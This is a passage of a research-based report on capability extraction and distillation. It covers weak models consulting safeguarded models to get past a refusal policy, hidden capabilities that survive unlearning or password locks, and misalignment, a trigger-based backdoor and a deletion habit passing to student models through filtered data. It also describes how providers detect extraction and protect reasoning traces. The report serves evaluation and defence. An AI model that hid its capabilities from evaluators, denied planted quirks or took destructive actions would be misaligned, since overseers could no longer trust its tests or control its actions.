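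So the data are consistent with the best weak model on CyBench closing anywhere from a third to more than three quarters of the gap. They show fairly clearly that the two Gemma models differ in how well they use help. The models' rows in the table cover different tasks because the larger Gemma had already solved more of them alone, but the paper's task-by-task results allow a direct comparison. All 14 tasks that qualified for the larger model with GPT-5.5 also qualified for the smaller one. With help, the larger model solved eight of them and the smaller one solved none. If the two were equally good at using help, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

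The results don't show which consulted model was more useful. Gemma-4-31B's percentages are higher with Opus, but on the eight CyBench tasks that qualified with both, Gemma solved only two more with Opus than with GPT-5.5 (seven versus five).

Size alone doesn't explain which weak models benefit. Muse is almost as large as the bigger Gemma but gained nothing on BountyBench. Without help, Qwen3.6-27B, the fourth weak model, solved 14 of 43 BountyBench tasks, the same number as Gemma-4-31B. But it solved none of its nine qualifying tasks with GPT-5.5 and only one of four with Opus. On one task that Russinovich and colleagues examined closely, Gemma succeeded after consulting Opus three times, while Muse consulted it 66 times over three attempts and failed every time, often because it lost track of what it had already established. A weak model apparently has to plan and check its work to benefit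 much from expert help.

The percentages also apply only to tasks chosen because the weak model had failed them. Across all 43 BountyBench tasks, GPT-5.5's help would raise the number Gemma-4-31B solves from 14 to 17, assuming it still solved everything it could solve before. That is a real gain, but describing it as "a third of the gap" makes it sound larger.

Choosing tasks that the weak model failed also means that luck can be mistaken for uplift. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt. About half the time, it will fail three attempts in a row (0.8³ = 0.51), and the task will qualify. Given three more attempts, it will succeed about half the time without help, but that success would count as uplift. The protocol gave the weak model new attempts with consultation but no matching set without it. Muse's failure on every qualifying BountyBench task suggests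 that lucky retries were uncommon for that model, but they could matter more for Gemma-4-31B, which may have been closer to solving some of its tasks. Repeating the unassisted runs would settle this with fairly little extra work.

### The added refusal policy

The test policy is a written instruction that the researchers added to every request. It tells the strong model to help with ordinary programming and defensive security but not with attacks. Russinovich and colleagues call their estimate conservative because the weak model had to get the strong model's help despite this extra restriction.

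That's true of the consultations, but the policy also created the refusals that the experiment depends on. Without it, GPT-5.5 and Opus solved the qualifying tasks when asked directly, even with their providers' own safeguards running. An attacker who wanted those tasks done would not have needed to consult the models piece by piece. The cybersecurity results therefore show how well a stricter policy would withstand this kind of attack, which is useful to a provider considering one, but they don't measure how much help an attacker can get despite current safeguards.

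A written instruction is also a fairly weak safeguard to test. A provider that decided to withhold such tasks could train the model to refuse them and add classifiers, and either measure might stop requests that the instruction let through.

### How much of the biology gain came from the tools

Russinovich and colleagues could not apply the same conditions to biology. Providers block so many direct requests that outsiders cannot establish what the strong models can do, and no program can check whether an answer would work. The researchers instead had a model score written answers from 0 to 100, using rubrics that a human expert had designed.

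| Setting | Average score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 62.3 | |
| With the tools, no consultation | 75.3 | 13.0 |
| With the tools and consultation | 83.1 | 7.8 |

Tools account for 13.0 of the 20.8 points gained, or 62.5%, and consultation added the other 7.8. Comparing only the first and last rows would make the strong model's contribution look more than two and a half times as large as it was. Comparing the assisted score with GPT-5.5's own would be even more misleading. GPT-5.5 scored about zero when asked directly because its safeguards blocked the requests, but an unrestricted model that anyone could run already scored 62.3 without GPT-5.5's help.

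Even the 13 points may not be a gain in skill. The tools came with context from the scoring rubric, so the weak model had some idea of what the judge would look for. The assisted model had the same context, so the context alone can't explain the further 7.8 points. But it may have made the help more valuable by showing the weak model which gaps to fill.

The 7.8-point difference is probably not random variation, since each average covers 200 answers, although these came from only 40 prompts. Its meaning is less clear because the judge, Grok-4.3, was also one of the two consulted models and might have favoured answers containing its own work. The average was 83.1 whether the weak model consulted Grok or GPT-5.5, which is mildly reassuring, but such a bias could have hidden worse help from Grok.

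A judge can also reward a fuller answer that is no more correct, as the keyword rubrics tested by Kaunismaa and colleagues did. The Microsoft rubrics are more sophisticated than keyword counts, but they would need to be tested on answers with planted errors before a higher score could count as evidence of better instructions. Nobody carried out any of the instructions, and Russinovich and colleagues say the scores measure the quality of the text, not whether anyone could succeed with it.

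I would put more weight on the cybersecurity results because they measure whether a program works, even though their samples are much smaller.

### Consultation compared with training

The 57% that Gemma-4-31B recovered on CyBench with GPT-5.5 isn't directly comparable to Llama's 39% in the chemistry experiment, because the first is a share of failed tasks and the second is a share of a gap between average scores. Nobody appears to have tested both methods with the same models on the same tasks, so there is no good basis for calling either more effective.

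Consulting a safeguarded model can give the weak model a particular fact or routine when it needs one, including something that a pretraining filter had kept from it. Training on harmless answers seems mainly to improve how the weak model uses what it already knows, but the improvement applies to every later task, including ones that nobody had in mind during training.

The provider also has more control over consultation than over a trained copy. It can cut off access at any time, and a new safeguard applies from the next request. The copy keeps its skill whatever the provider does, and its owner can share the file with people who never have to contact the provider.

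Consultation has one advantage for the attacker over a finished copy, because it improves whenever the provider releases a better model, while the copy stays as good as its last training run. Better open-weight models could raise or lower the gain from consultation, because they need less help but can make better use of it. Jones and colleagues generally found higher success rates when either the unrestricted model or the safeguarded one was stronger. Russinovich and colleagues expect larger weak models to gain more than theirs did, though they haven't tested this.

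Cutting off an attacker's access also doesn't take back the answers they have already received, and they can train a model on those answers later.

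## Why a derived model can look safer than it is

A derived model is one made by fine-tuning another model, distilling it or editing its weights. An evaluator often gets little more than the finished file and its maker's account of it. A model can refuse dangerous requests, do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and have been made with filtered training data and a very small computing budget, yet still be dangerous or become dangerous with a little further training.

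### Unlearned knowledge can come back

Refusals can hide an intact capability, as they did in gpt-oss. Unlearning goes after the capability itself. It is further training that aims to delete particular knowledge and leave the rest alone. One common method partly reverses ordinary training:

loss = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

L(forget) is the usual training loss on text about the unwanted subject, L(retain) is the loss on other text, and α sets how much the other text counts. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the subject comes up. Developers can also train the model on wrong answers.

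After unlearning, a model may fail questions on a subject because the information is gone or because it has only learned to stop producing the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to distinguish these cases. Under their strict definition of removal, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, nobody could tell from the weights whether the model had originally learned 1948 or 1949.

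Nobody can directly check whether unlearning has removed facts from a model's weights, so the researchers approximated the check with an attack. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked it about the remaining fifth. The retraining could not have taught it those answers, so any it got right must still have been in the weights.

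Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B, with 785 multiple-choice questions in each set. Three of the sets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: dates, academic subjects, and hazardous knowledge related to weapons. Deeb and Roger measured:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. That figure slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing among four options already gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a model that knew nothing would show a recovery rate of 31%, and a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Measured only by the scores above chance, the attack would still have recovered 83% of the knowledge.

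Unlearning worked better on facts that the researchers had added themselves by fine-tuning the model on made-up birthdays for made-up people. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35%, not far above guessing. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that a developer who tests unlearning on freshly added facts may overestimate how well it works.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A model might hide each fact in a different way, and then retraining on some facts would not expose the others. The method also works only for facts. With a skill such as programming, practice on one problem helps with the next, so an evaluator could not tell whether retraining had uncovered the skill or taught it.

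### Hidden skills and password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by deliberately hiding models' skills. They trained models to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because they knew what each model could do, they could check whether a given test would reveal those skills without the password.

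An evaluator who only prompted these models would have judged them weak. Light fine-tuning usually revealed their hidden abilities. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one carries less information. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, including some that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

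The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When trained on answers from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but stayed below its own best, however many answers it saw. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade attempts, also often worked, unless the available examples were too poor to start from.

These models were small by today's standards, and a lock added by fine-tuning may be easier to undo than one that arises in some other way, although models locked from the start of their training gave broadly similar results. The more serious problem is that nobody could write good examples of skills beyond those of the best human experts, so fine-tuning might fail to reveal such a skill in a model that has it.

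### What a sound test includes

The evaluator should remove a derived model's refusals before measuring anything. They should then fine-tune the model on good examples of related tasks, keep the test questions out of that training, and try several training settings, because one unsuccessful run proves very little. The model should also have the tools and repeated attempts that a real user would have.

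The test needs a comparison too, ideally a similar model that never learned the subject and gets the same fine-tuning. Suppose a derived model scores 26% on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge, which is about chance, and 68% after fine-tuning. If the comparison model goes from 26% to 31%, then roughly 37 of the 42 points came from something the derived model already had. If it also reaches 68%, the fine-tuning taught the subject, and the derived model was probably as ignorant as it looked. (An attacker could teach it just as easily, of course, so that result is only partly reassuring.)

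It also helps to test the parent model. If the parent is good at a dangerous task that the derived model fails, the failure is more likely to hide a real ability than if the parent had failed too. Even a careful test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, because someone else may find a better way to draw the skill out.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Developers often inspect the training data as well as the model, and remove anything that refers to the behaviour they want to avoid. This assumes that a student model can learn a trait only from text related to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this assumption can fail.

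Researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out anything that was not a plain list and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. Training raised how often this student named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%, though its training data contained only numbers and punctuation.

Worse traits passed too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the journal version of the work, describes a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers had it solve school mathematics problems, then trained a student only on solutions that were correct and that another model judged harmless. About 8% of the student's replies to neutral questions were misaligned, and some recommended murder. The figure was below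 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights, passed preferences to each other, but most other pairs of different models did not. This is good evidence that the numbers contained no hidden reference to owls, since a different model should have picked that up too.

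Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain the pattern. A simple case of it goes as follows. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's training changes those weights by a small step d. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs have then shifted by about Jd. If the student trains to match them, with squared error as the loss, its own weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between the two movements is:

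d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs were about. It stays where it is only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student trains on. With a different base model the argument doesn't hold, because the same step d would have a different effect in another network. The theorem covers one small step and gives only its direction, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after a full training run.

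In practice the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that it vanished when all of a model's weights were trained. It appeared only with LoRA, a popular method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights, and only when that set was neither too small nor too large. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three open-weight models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on LoRA. The theorem doesn't assume LoRA, so "artifact" may be too strong a word, but present evidence suggests that a developer who trains all the weights has less to worry about.

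Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could go undetected when the model was tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. They trained a Qwen student to like wolves, using a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt but in 0.9% with Qwen's usual one, so an evaluator using the usual prompt would probably have missed the trait.

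### Unsafe habits in agents

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a habit of deleting things, which is closer to a real danger than a liking for wolves. They trained a teacher to choose deletion and then had it write plans for safe tasks such as reading files. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "purge", and trained students on the rest. They then tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which an agent could either delete something or take a milder step.

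| Measure | Original model | Student of a teacher that prefers reversible actions | Student of the deleting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a destructive action first, single reply | 1.2% | 6.9% | 35.5% |
| Chose a destructive action first, several steps | 3.2% | 4.9% | 24.9% |
| Ended with something destroyed, several steps | 6.4% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

The middle column matters because training on short, decisive plans makes any agent quicker to act. The effect on the deleting teacher's student was much larger. But the results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% on the first measure, so the averages are rough.

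A second filter, in which another model checked all 1,200 remaining plans and flagged only one, didn't make the next set of students any safer. Dang and colleagues couldn't find what carried the habit. The first filter may have helped pass it on. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, so the mix of tasks left may have held a pattern that wasn't visible in any single plan.

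The students would also have passed many ordinary safety tests. They nearly always obeyed when the task explicitly forbade deletion, and their general knowledge had barely changed. The habit appeared when the instructions left room for judgement, so an evaluator would have to test them on tasks of that kind.

### Whether skills pass the same way

Those experiments concern traits and tendencies. A student that acquires a preference for owls, or a tendency to delete files, had already learned about owls and file deletion. The experiments don't show whether a student can gain a skill it lacks from unrelated text, which matters more for capability laundering.

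In October 2026, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Owls* with a skill that no model could have met before. They built a small network with random weights, which turns four numbers into four others by an arbitrary rule, and trained a teacher to predict its outputs. The teacher's predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in those outputs. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answers to everyday requests, and the researchers removed all digits and anything related to the task. A student from the same base model, trained on this material, accounted for 38% of the variation. A simple linear formula fitted to the real data accounts for 27%, so the student had learned some of the rule, but not much.

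The researchers also trained this student on the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next words, which an outsider normally wouldn't have. A student trained only on the text accounted for none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

A skill that the student already had in weak form passed more easily. Training on a teacher's ordinary answers raised one model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a different training set-up. The teachers scored more than 95%. A student from another model family scored 9.5% with the training, about the same as without it.

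Laundering usually goes from one company's model to another's and relies on text alone, and these skills did not pass under those conditions. So subliminal learning probably explains little of the chemistry result, where the gain also depended on what Claude's answers were about.

The danger is greater inside a single company that trains new models on the outputs of old ones. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on part of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and no others. An evaluator who never used a woman's name would have seen a normal model.

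### When distillation leaves something behind

Distillation can also make the removal of a capability last, but it does not always do so. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that knew English and Korean to copy one that had never seen Korean, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When the researchers then taught both models Korean, the one that had known it before learned much faster, because much of the Korean was still in its weights.

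They also trained a student with random starting weights to copy the same English-only model, and that student learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. The result largely held when the teacher was an ordinary unlearned model, which still had Korean somewhere in its weights but no longer produced it. The teacher's outputs didn't show that knowledge, so a student that started with random weights had no way to acquire it.

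Training a student model from scratch takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repairing the model by distillation. More noise made the removal more durable, but the repair took more computing. At the strongest setting, the model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computing.

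The Korean model had only 100 million parameters, and a companion experiment on arithmetic was similarly small. When tested on hazardous knowledge in a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, the method still slowed relearning, but it lowered general knowledge scores by about 5% and did not clearly outperform other methods. The researchers attribute these shortcomings to too little repair training, which seems plausible but has not been shown.

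Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes using the same effect against misalignment, meaning aims or habits that a model's developers did not intend. To make a model capable, a developer may have to train it on tasks that also teach it to cheat. The developer can then use that model as a teacher, training a student model on its outputs but leaving out those that involve cheating. The proposal could fail if some bad outputs are too subtle to catch, or if the clean outputs carry enough information about the teacher for the student to end up with the same internal structure, which is roughly what happens in subliminal learning.

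Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, propose distilling a powerful model that a developer distrusts into a weaker one that it trusts. If the teacher's misalignment passes to the student, the student may be worse at hiding it, which would expose the teacher's. If it doesn't pass, the developer has a more capable model that it can still trust. The plan fails if the student gets both the misalignment and the ability to conceal it.

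Prasanna and colleagues tested whether distillation can expose a secret. They used 14 models with planted quirks, such as a slight bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, which other researchers had trained the models to deny. They distilled each model, on everyday chat, into the ordinary Llama model it came from. When asked directly, the original models revealed their quirks 22% of the time and the students 65%. The students' figure uses the highest rate each reached at any point in training, which raises it, though the researchers report that the finding does not depend on this choice. Some students revealed their quirks more often early in training than later, so they may have picked up the quirk before the tendency to deny it. A smaller Llama with a different base revealed the quirks only 18% of the time.

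For the opposite aim, they had a Qwen model with a favourite animal teach mathematics to a Llama model. Ordinary distillation taught the student the mathematics but also raised its preference for the animal to 34%. When the researchers used a sixteenth as many examples and repeated each one 16 times, the preference fell to 2% and the student did as well at mathematics as before. The reason isn't fully understood, but the researchers suspect that a student that memorises particular wordings picks up less of the faint pattern behind them. A favourite animal is a very simple stand-in for misalignment, and none of these models was trying to outwit an audit.

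The Qwen result is an exception to the rule about shared base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between models when the prompts cover many subjects, as everyday chat does. Simple preferences may pass more easily than complicated secrets.

Whether a student model picks up a property of its teacher seems to depend mainly on the student's starting weights and on whether the teacher's outputs show that property.

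| Where the student starts | A skill that the outputs do not show | A tendency that the outputs do not show |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own base model | Stays if the base model had it; a new skill may pass in part | Can pass, at least with LoRA |
| Another pretrained model | Stays if that model had it; did not pass in the one test | Usually does not pass, though simple preferences have |
| Random weights | Stayed behind in tests on small models | Did not pass in a small image classifier |

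If the teacher's outputs show a skill, a student model can learn it from any of these starting points. Access to the teacher's probabilities can also help.

The student model in capability laundering nearly always starts from a pretrained open-weight model, because that is far cheaper than training from scratch. It therefore keeps whatever dangerous knowledge that model had. A developer's claim that a student learned only from a teacher made safe by unlearning is good reason for confidence only if the student started from random weights.

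### Why compute thresholds miss derived models

Regulators can't test every model this thoroughly, so they need a quick way to pick out the ones that matter. Several laws go by the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider then has to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

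A standard estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. Suppose somebody takes an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which its developer pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it on 20 billion tokens of a frontier model's answers. Writing those answers takes only the two operations per parameter, and the table assumes the frontier model uses a trillion parameters for each token.

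| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the open-weight model | 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Training it on the answers | 6 × 30 billion × 20 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| Generating the answers | 2 × 1 trillion × 20 billion | 4 × 10²² |
| Total | | about 2.74 × 10²⁴ |

The total is a little over a quarter of the threshold. Distillation adds very little to it, yet its 20 billion tokens are about 2,000 times what Kaunismaa and colleagues used in the chemistry experiment. A model of this size would need to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations.

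The Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, count the computing used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data towards the total. The table therefore includes a line for synthetic data. But the recitals do not list the computing used to train the teacher.

Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. In the example, that would mean training on 5 trillion tokens, 250 times as many as the distillation used, so whoever did the distilling would normally take on none of a model provider's duties. The rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it classes a modification that takes little computing as minor, and the experiments on refusals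 and harmless answers show that this can be wrong.

The Commission can still bring a model below the threshold under the stricter rules, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Under the Act, it must consider the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how widely people use the model. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a wide reach.

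Measuring reach by registered users is unlikely to catch a derived model that people download and run privately. Benchmark results are more promising because they measure what the model can do, regardless of the resources used to make it. But somebody has to notice the model and test it, and if they test it only as released, its refusals could keep the score low.

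## How providers detect and limit extraction

Anyone extracting capabilities from a closed model has to send requests to its provider, so the provider can notice the extraction while it is happening. A single request usually isn't enough to reveal it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which many ordinary customers might write. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

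### What the traffic shows

Anthropic published that account in February 2026, after tracing three campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The signs it describes are a huge volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, prompts with a repetitive structure, and content unusually valuable for training a model. For instance, some user accounts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces scores for reinforcement learning. In the campaign Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, user accounts also synchronized their requests and shared payment methods.

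Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists further signs of extraction from a joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued in September 2026. Some accounts run around the clock, without a human user's idle periods. Some new subscriptions reach their usage limits almost at once, or show an odd balance between subscription use and use through the API, the interface through which other software calls a model. The identifying details attached to an account's requests may also change suddenly.

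Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A company with an automated help desk sends requests all night, and a university group running a benchmark may send thousands of nearly identical prompts in an afternoon. Honest developers also use models as graders. A provider must therefore combine several weak signs before it can conclude much about an account.

### From weak signs to a judgement

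Anthropic says it has built classifiers for the patterns typical of distillation, "behavioral fingerprinting" systems, and tools that look for coordination across large numbers of accounts. It has not published how they weigh the evidence, but any such system has to do something close to this:

odds after a sign = odds before × (how often extractors show the sign / how often honest customers do)

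Suppose that 30,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are extracting. Before the provider looks at any traffic, the odds that a given account is extracting are about 1 to 332. Now suppose an account keeps sending requests of a kind that extractors send only 1.05 times as often as honest customers. If each request counts as independent evidence, the odds rise to about 1 to 204 after ten requests, roughly even after 119, and about 52 to 1 after 200.

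An operator who spreads those 200 requests over 20 accounts sends only ten from each, and every account stays at 1 to 204. But if the provider can link the accounts, through a shared payment card or matching timing, it can count their requests together and get back to strong evidence. This is why so much of the work goes into clustering, which means grouping accounts that appear to belong together. (The example is too generous to the provider, because one customer's requests tend to resemble each other. The hundredth request from a help desk adds much less information than the first.)

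OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a real case of this kind, and the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the numbers. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that matched one pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. They came from more than 4,000 users, an average of fewer than four each, so a per-account limit on suspicious requests might have caught very few of them. Investigators then looked for related patterns and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted their activity by 28 July.

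### False alarms

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when its target is rare. Suppose a detector screening the same 10 million accounts catches 90% of the extractors and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Extracting | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 30,000 | 9,970,000 |
| Accounts flagged | 27,000 | 9,970 |

The detector correctly clears 99.9% of honest accounts, but 27% of the accounts it flags are honest. If enforcement reduced the number of extracting accounts to 3,000, the same detector would flag 2,700 of them and still flag about 10,000 honest accounts, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong. As extraction becomes rarer, a provider needs a more accurate detector to keep the share of wrong flags from rising.

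In October 2026, Anthropic reported a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its own defences. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* links the rate loosely to the safety system. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* links it to a two-stage classifier, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* says this classifier checks requests for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The rate therefore most likely means that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, so its unit almost certainly differs from that of the similar figure in the example. None of the three reports gives a rate for accounts that Anthropic wrongly banned.

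If a filter wrongly blocks exactly 0.1% of harmless requests, a customer who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A provider that banned accounts after a single flag would therefore soon lose many of its busiest honest customers. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, in cases where it estimates the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated probing expensive, but honest customers will occasionally pay for requests blocked by mistake.

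Providers commonly reduce false positives by running a second, slower classifier on the requests that the first one flags. If the first wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests and the second clears 95% of those, only 0.1% of harmless requests stay flagged. However, the second classifier also clears some real extraction attempts.

### Attributing a campaign

Linking accounts can show that a campaign exists without showing who runs it. To identify the operators, Anthropic compared the requests' internet addresses, the infrastructure they came through, and their metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata seem to have been especially useful, because they led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. With MiniMax, Anthropic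 also checked the campaign's timing against the company's public product plans. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

A match with named employees is hard to explain innocently if the details are genuine. Timing is weaker evidence, because AI companies release models so often that almost any campaign will fit some release. The switch to the new Claude shows that the operators wanted the best teacher available, but any distiller would want that, so it does little to identify them. Addresses can also mislead, since operators often use intermediaries that resell access to other customers.

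OpenAI was more cautious about its July case. It attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the operators were a single actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence even for the core cluster. Anthropic, too, mostly describes its evidence rather than publishing it. Providers have decent reasons to withhold their records, which contain customers' data, and publishing them would show operators which details had exposed them. Outsiders therefore have to take the attribution largely on trust. The American agencies name the same companies in their advisory, which gives the attribution some support, but they may have relied partly on information from the providers.

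### Protecting the reasoning

Providers put much of their effort into hiding reasoning traces. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, these traces taught a student model far more than written solutions alone. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers a summary instead of the full reasoning. In a long conversation the model still needs its earlier reasoning, so the provider sends it to the customer encrypted, and the customer's software returns it with the next request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, security researchers found weaknesses in these protections at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July 2026, and their attacks stopped working after they reported the weaknesses.

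Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one of the newer protections, a check that encrypted reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it. Anthropic's servers reject the request if someone has changed the earlier messages, instructions or tools. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since the end of August on some slightly older models, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it.

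This rule inconveniences some honest developers, whose software may shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier parts, or add and remove tools during a task. They can change their software, or they can let Anthropic drop the old reasoning, in which case the model continues without it and may produce a lot more text. Anthropic has released replacements for the most common of these techniques. Developers can tell when their edits break the rule, because they get an error message or a list of what the system dropped.

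IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol discard protected reasoning if somebody has altered the messages before it, and that older models with weaker safeguards cannot read it. OpenAI also trains the models to refuse requests for their reasoning and runs classifiers on inputs and outputs.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards with automated attackers that adapt to the model's responses, and pooled the results from six attacking models. According to OpenAI, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable.

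Even 0.9% might be enough for someone who wants a single dangerous answer, because they can keep trying. Distillation needs thousands of traces, so the number of attempts per trace matters more. If the figures are chances per attempt, an extractor needed about two attempts for each trace from an earlier request before the change and now needs about 500. For the current request, the number rises from about four to about 111. Each failed attempt also gives the provider more evidence for detecting the campaign. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the new safeguards from that of the new model, and the attackers were OpenAI's own.

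Anthropic reported in October that, in actual traffic, distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before. Besides using the new checks and the classifier, it had been banning accounts quickly, sometimes within two hours of the start of an operation. KultureGeek notes that the measurement covers only Anthropic's own platform, so some extractors may have moved to another provider. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system. In addition, a provider can count only the extraction it recognises. If some operators found a method that Anthropic's detectors miss, their tokens would go uncounted and the defence would look better than it was.

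These large effects make it much harder to copy how a frontier model reasons. They do much less to protect its visible answers, which are still useful for training, as OpenAI's own cybersecurity study showed. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the reasoning summaries that commercial frontier models provide, and these students also gained some ability. The chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues used Claude's ordinary answers, so better protection for hidden reasoning would not have prevented it.

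### Making answers poor training data

A provider could instead change the text it sends so that people can still use it but a model learns little from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to do this as the teacher writes. The provider doesn't know which model an extractor will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called a proxy. For each token x that the teacher might write next, the method estimates Δ(x), which is how much training on x would raise the proxy's loss on some chosen task. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to:

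exp[log p(x) / T + λ × Δ(x)]

Here p(x) is the teacher's usual probability for the token, T is the temperature, and λ sets how strongly the defence interferes. Suppose two tokens normally have probabilities of 60% and 40%, T is 1, and λ × Δ(x) is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.66, so the teacher now writes the second token 52% of the time, up from 40%. Both tokens are still plausible continuations, but the teacher now slightly favours the one that would teach a student worse.

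Calculating Δ(x) directly would take a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a second copy of the proxy, whose weights they shift by a small amount ε in the direction that makes it worse at the task:

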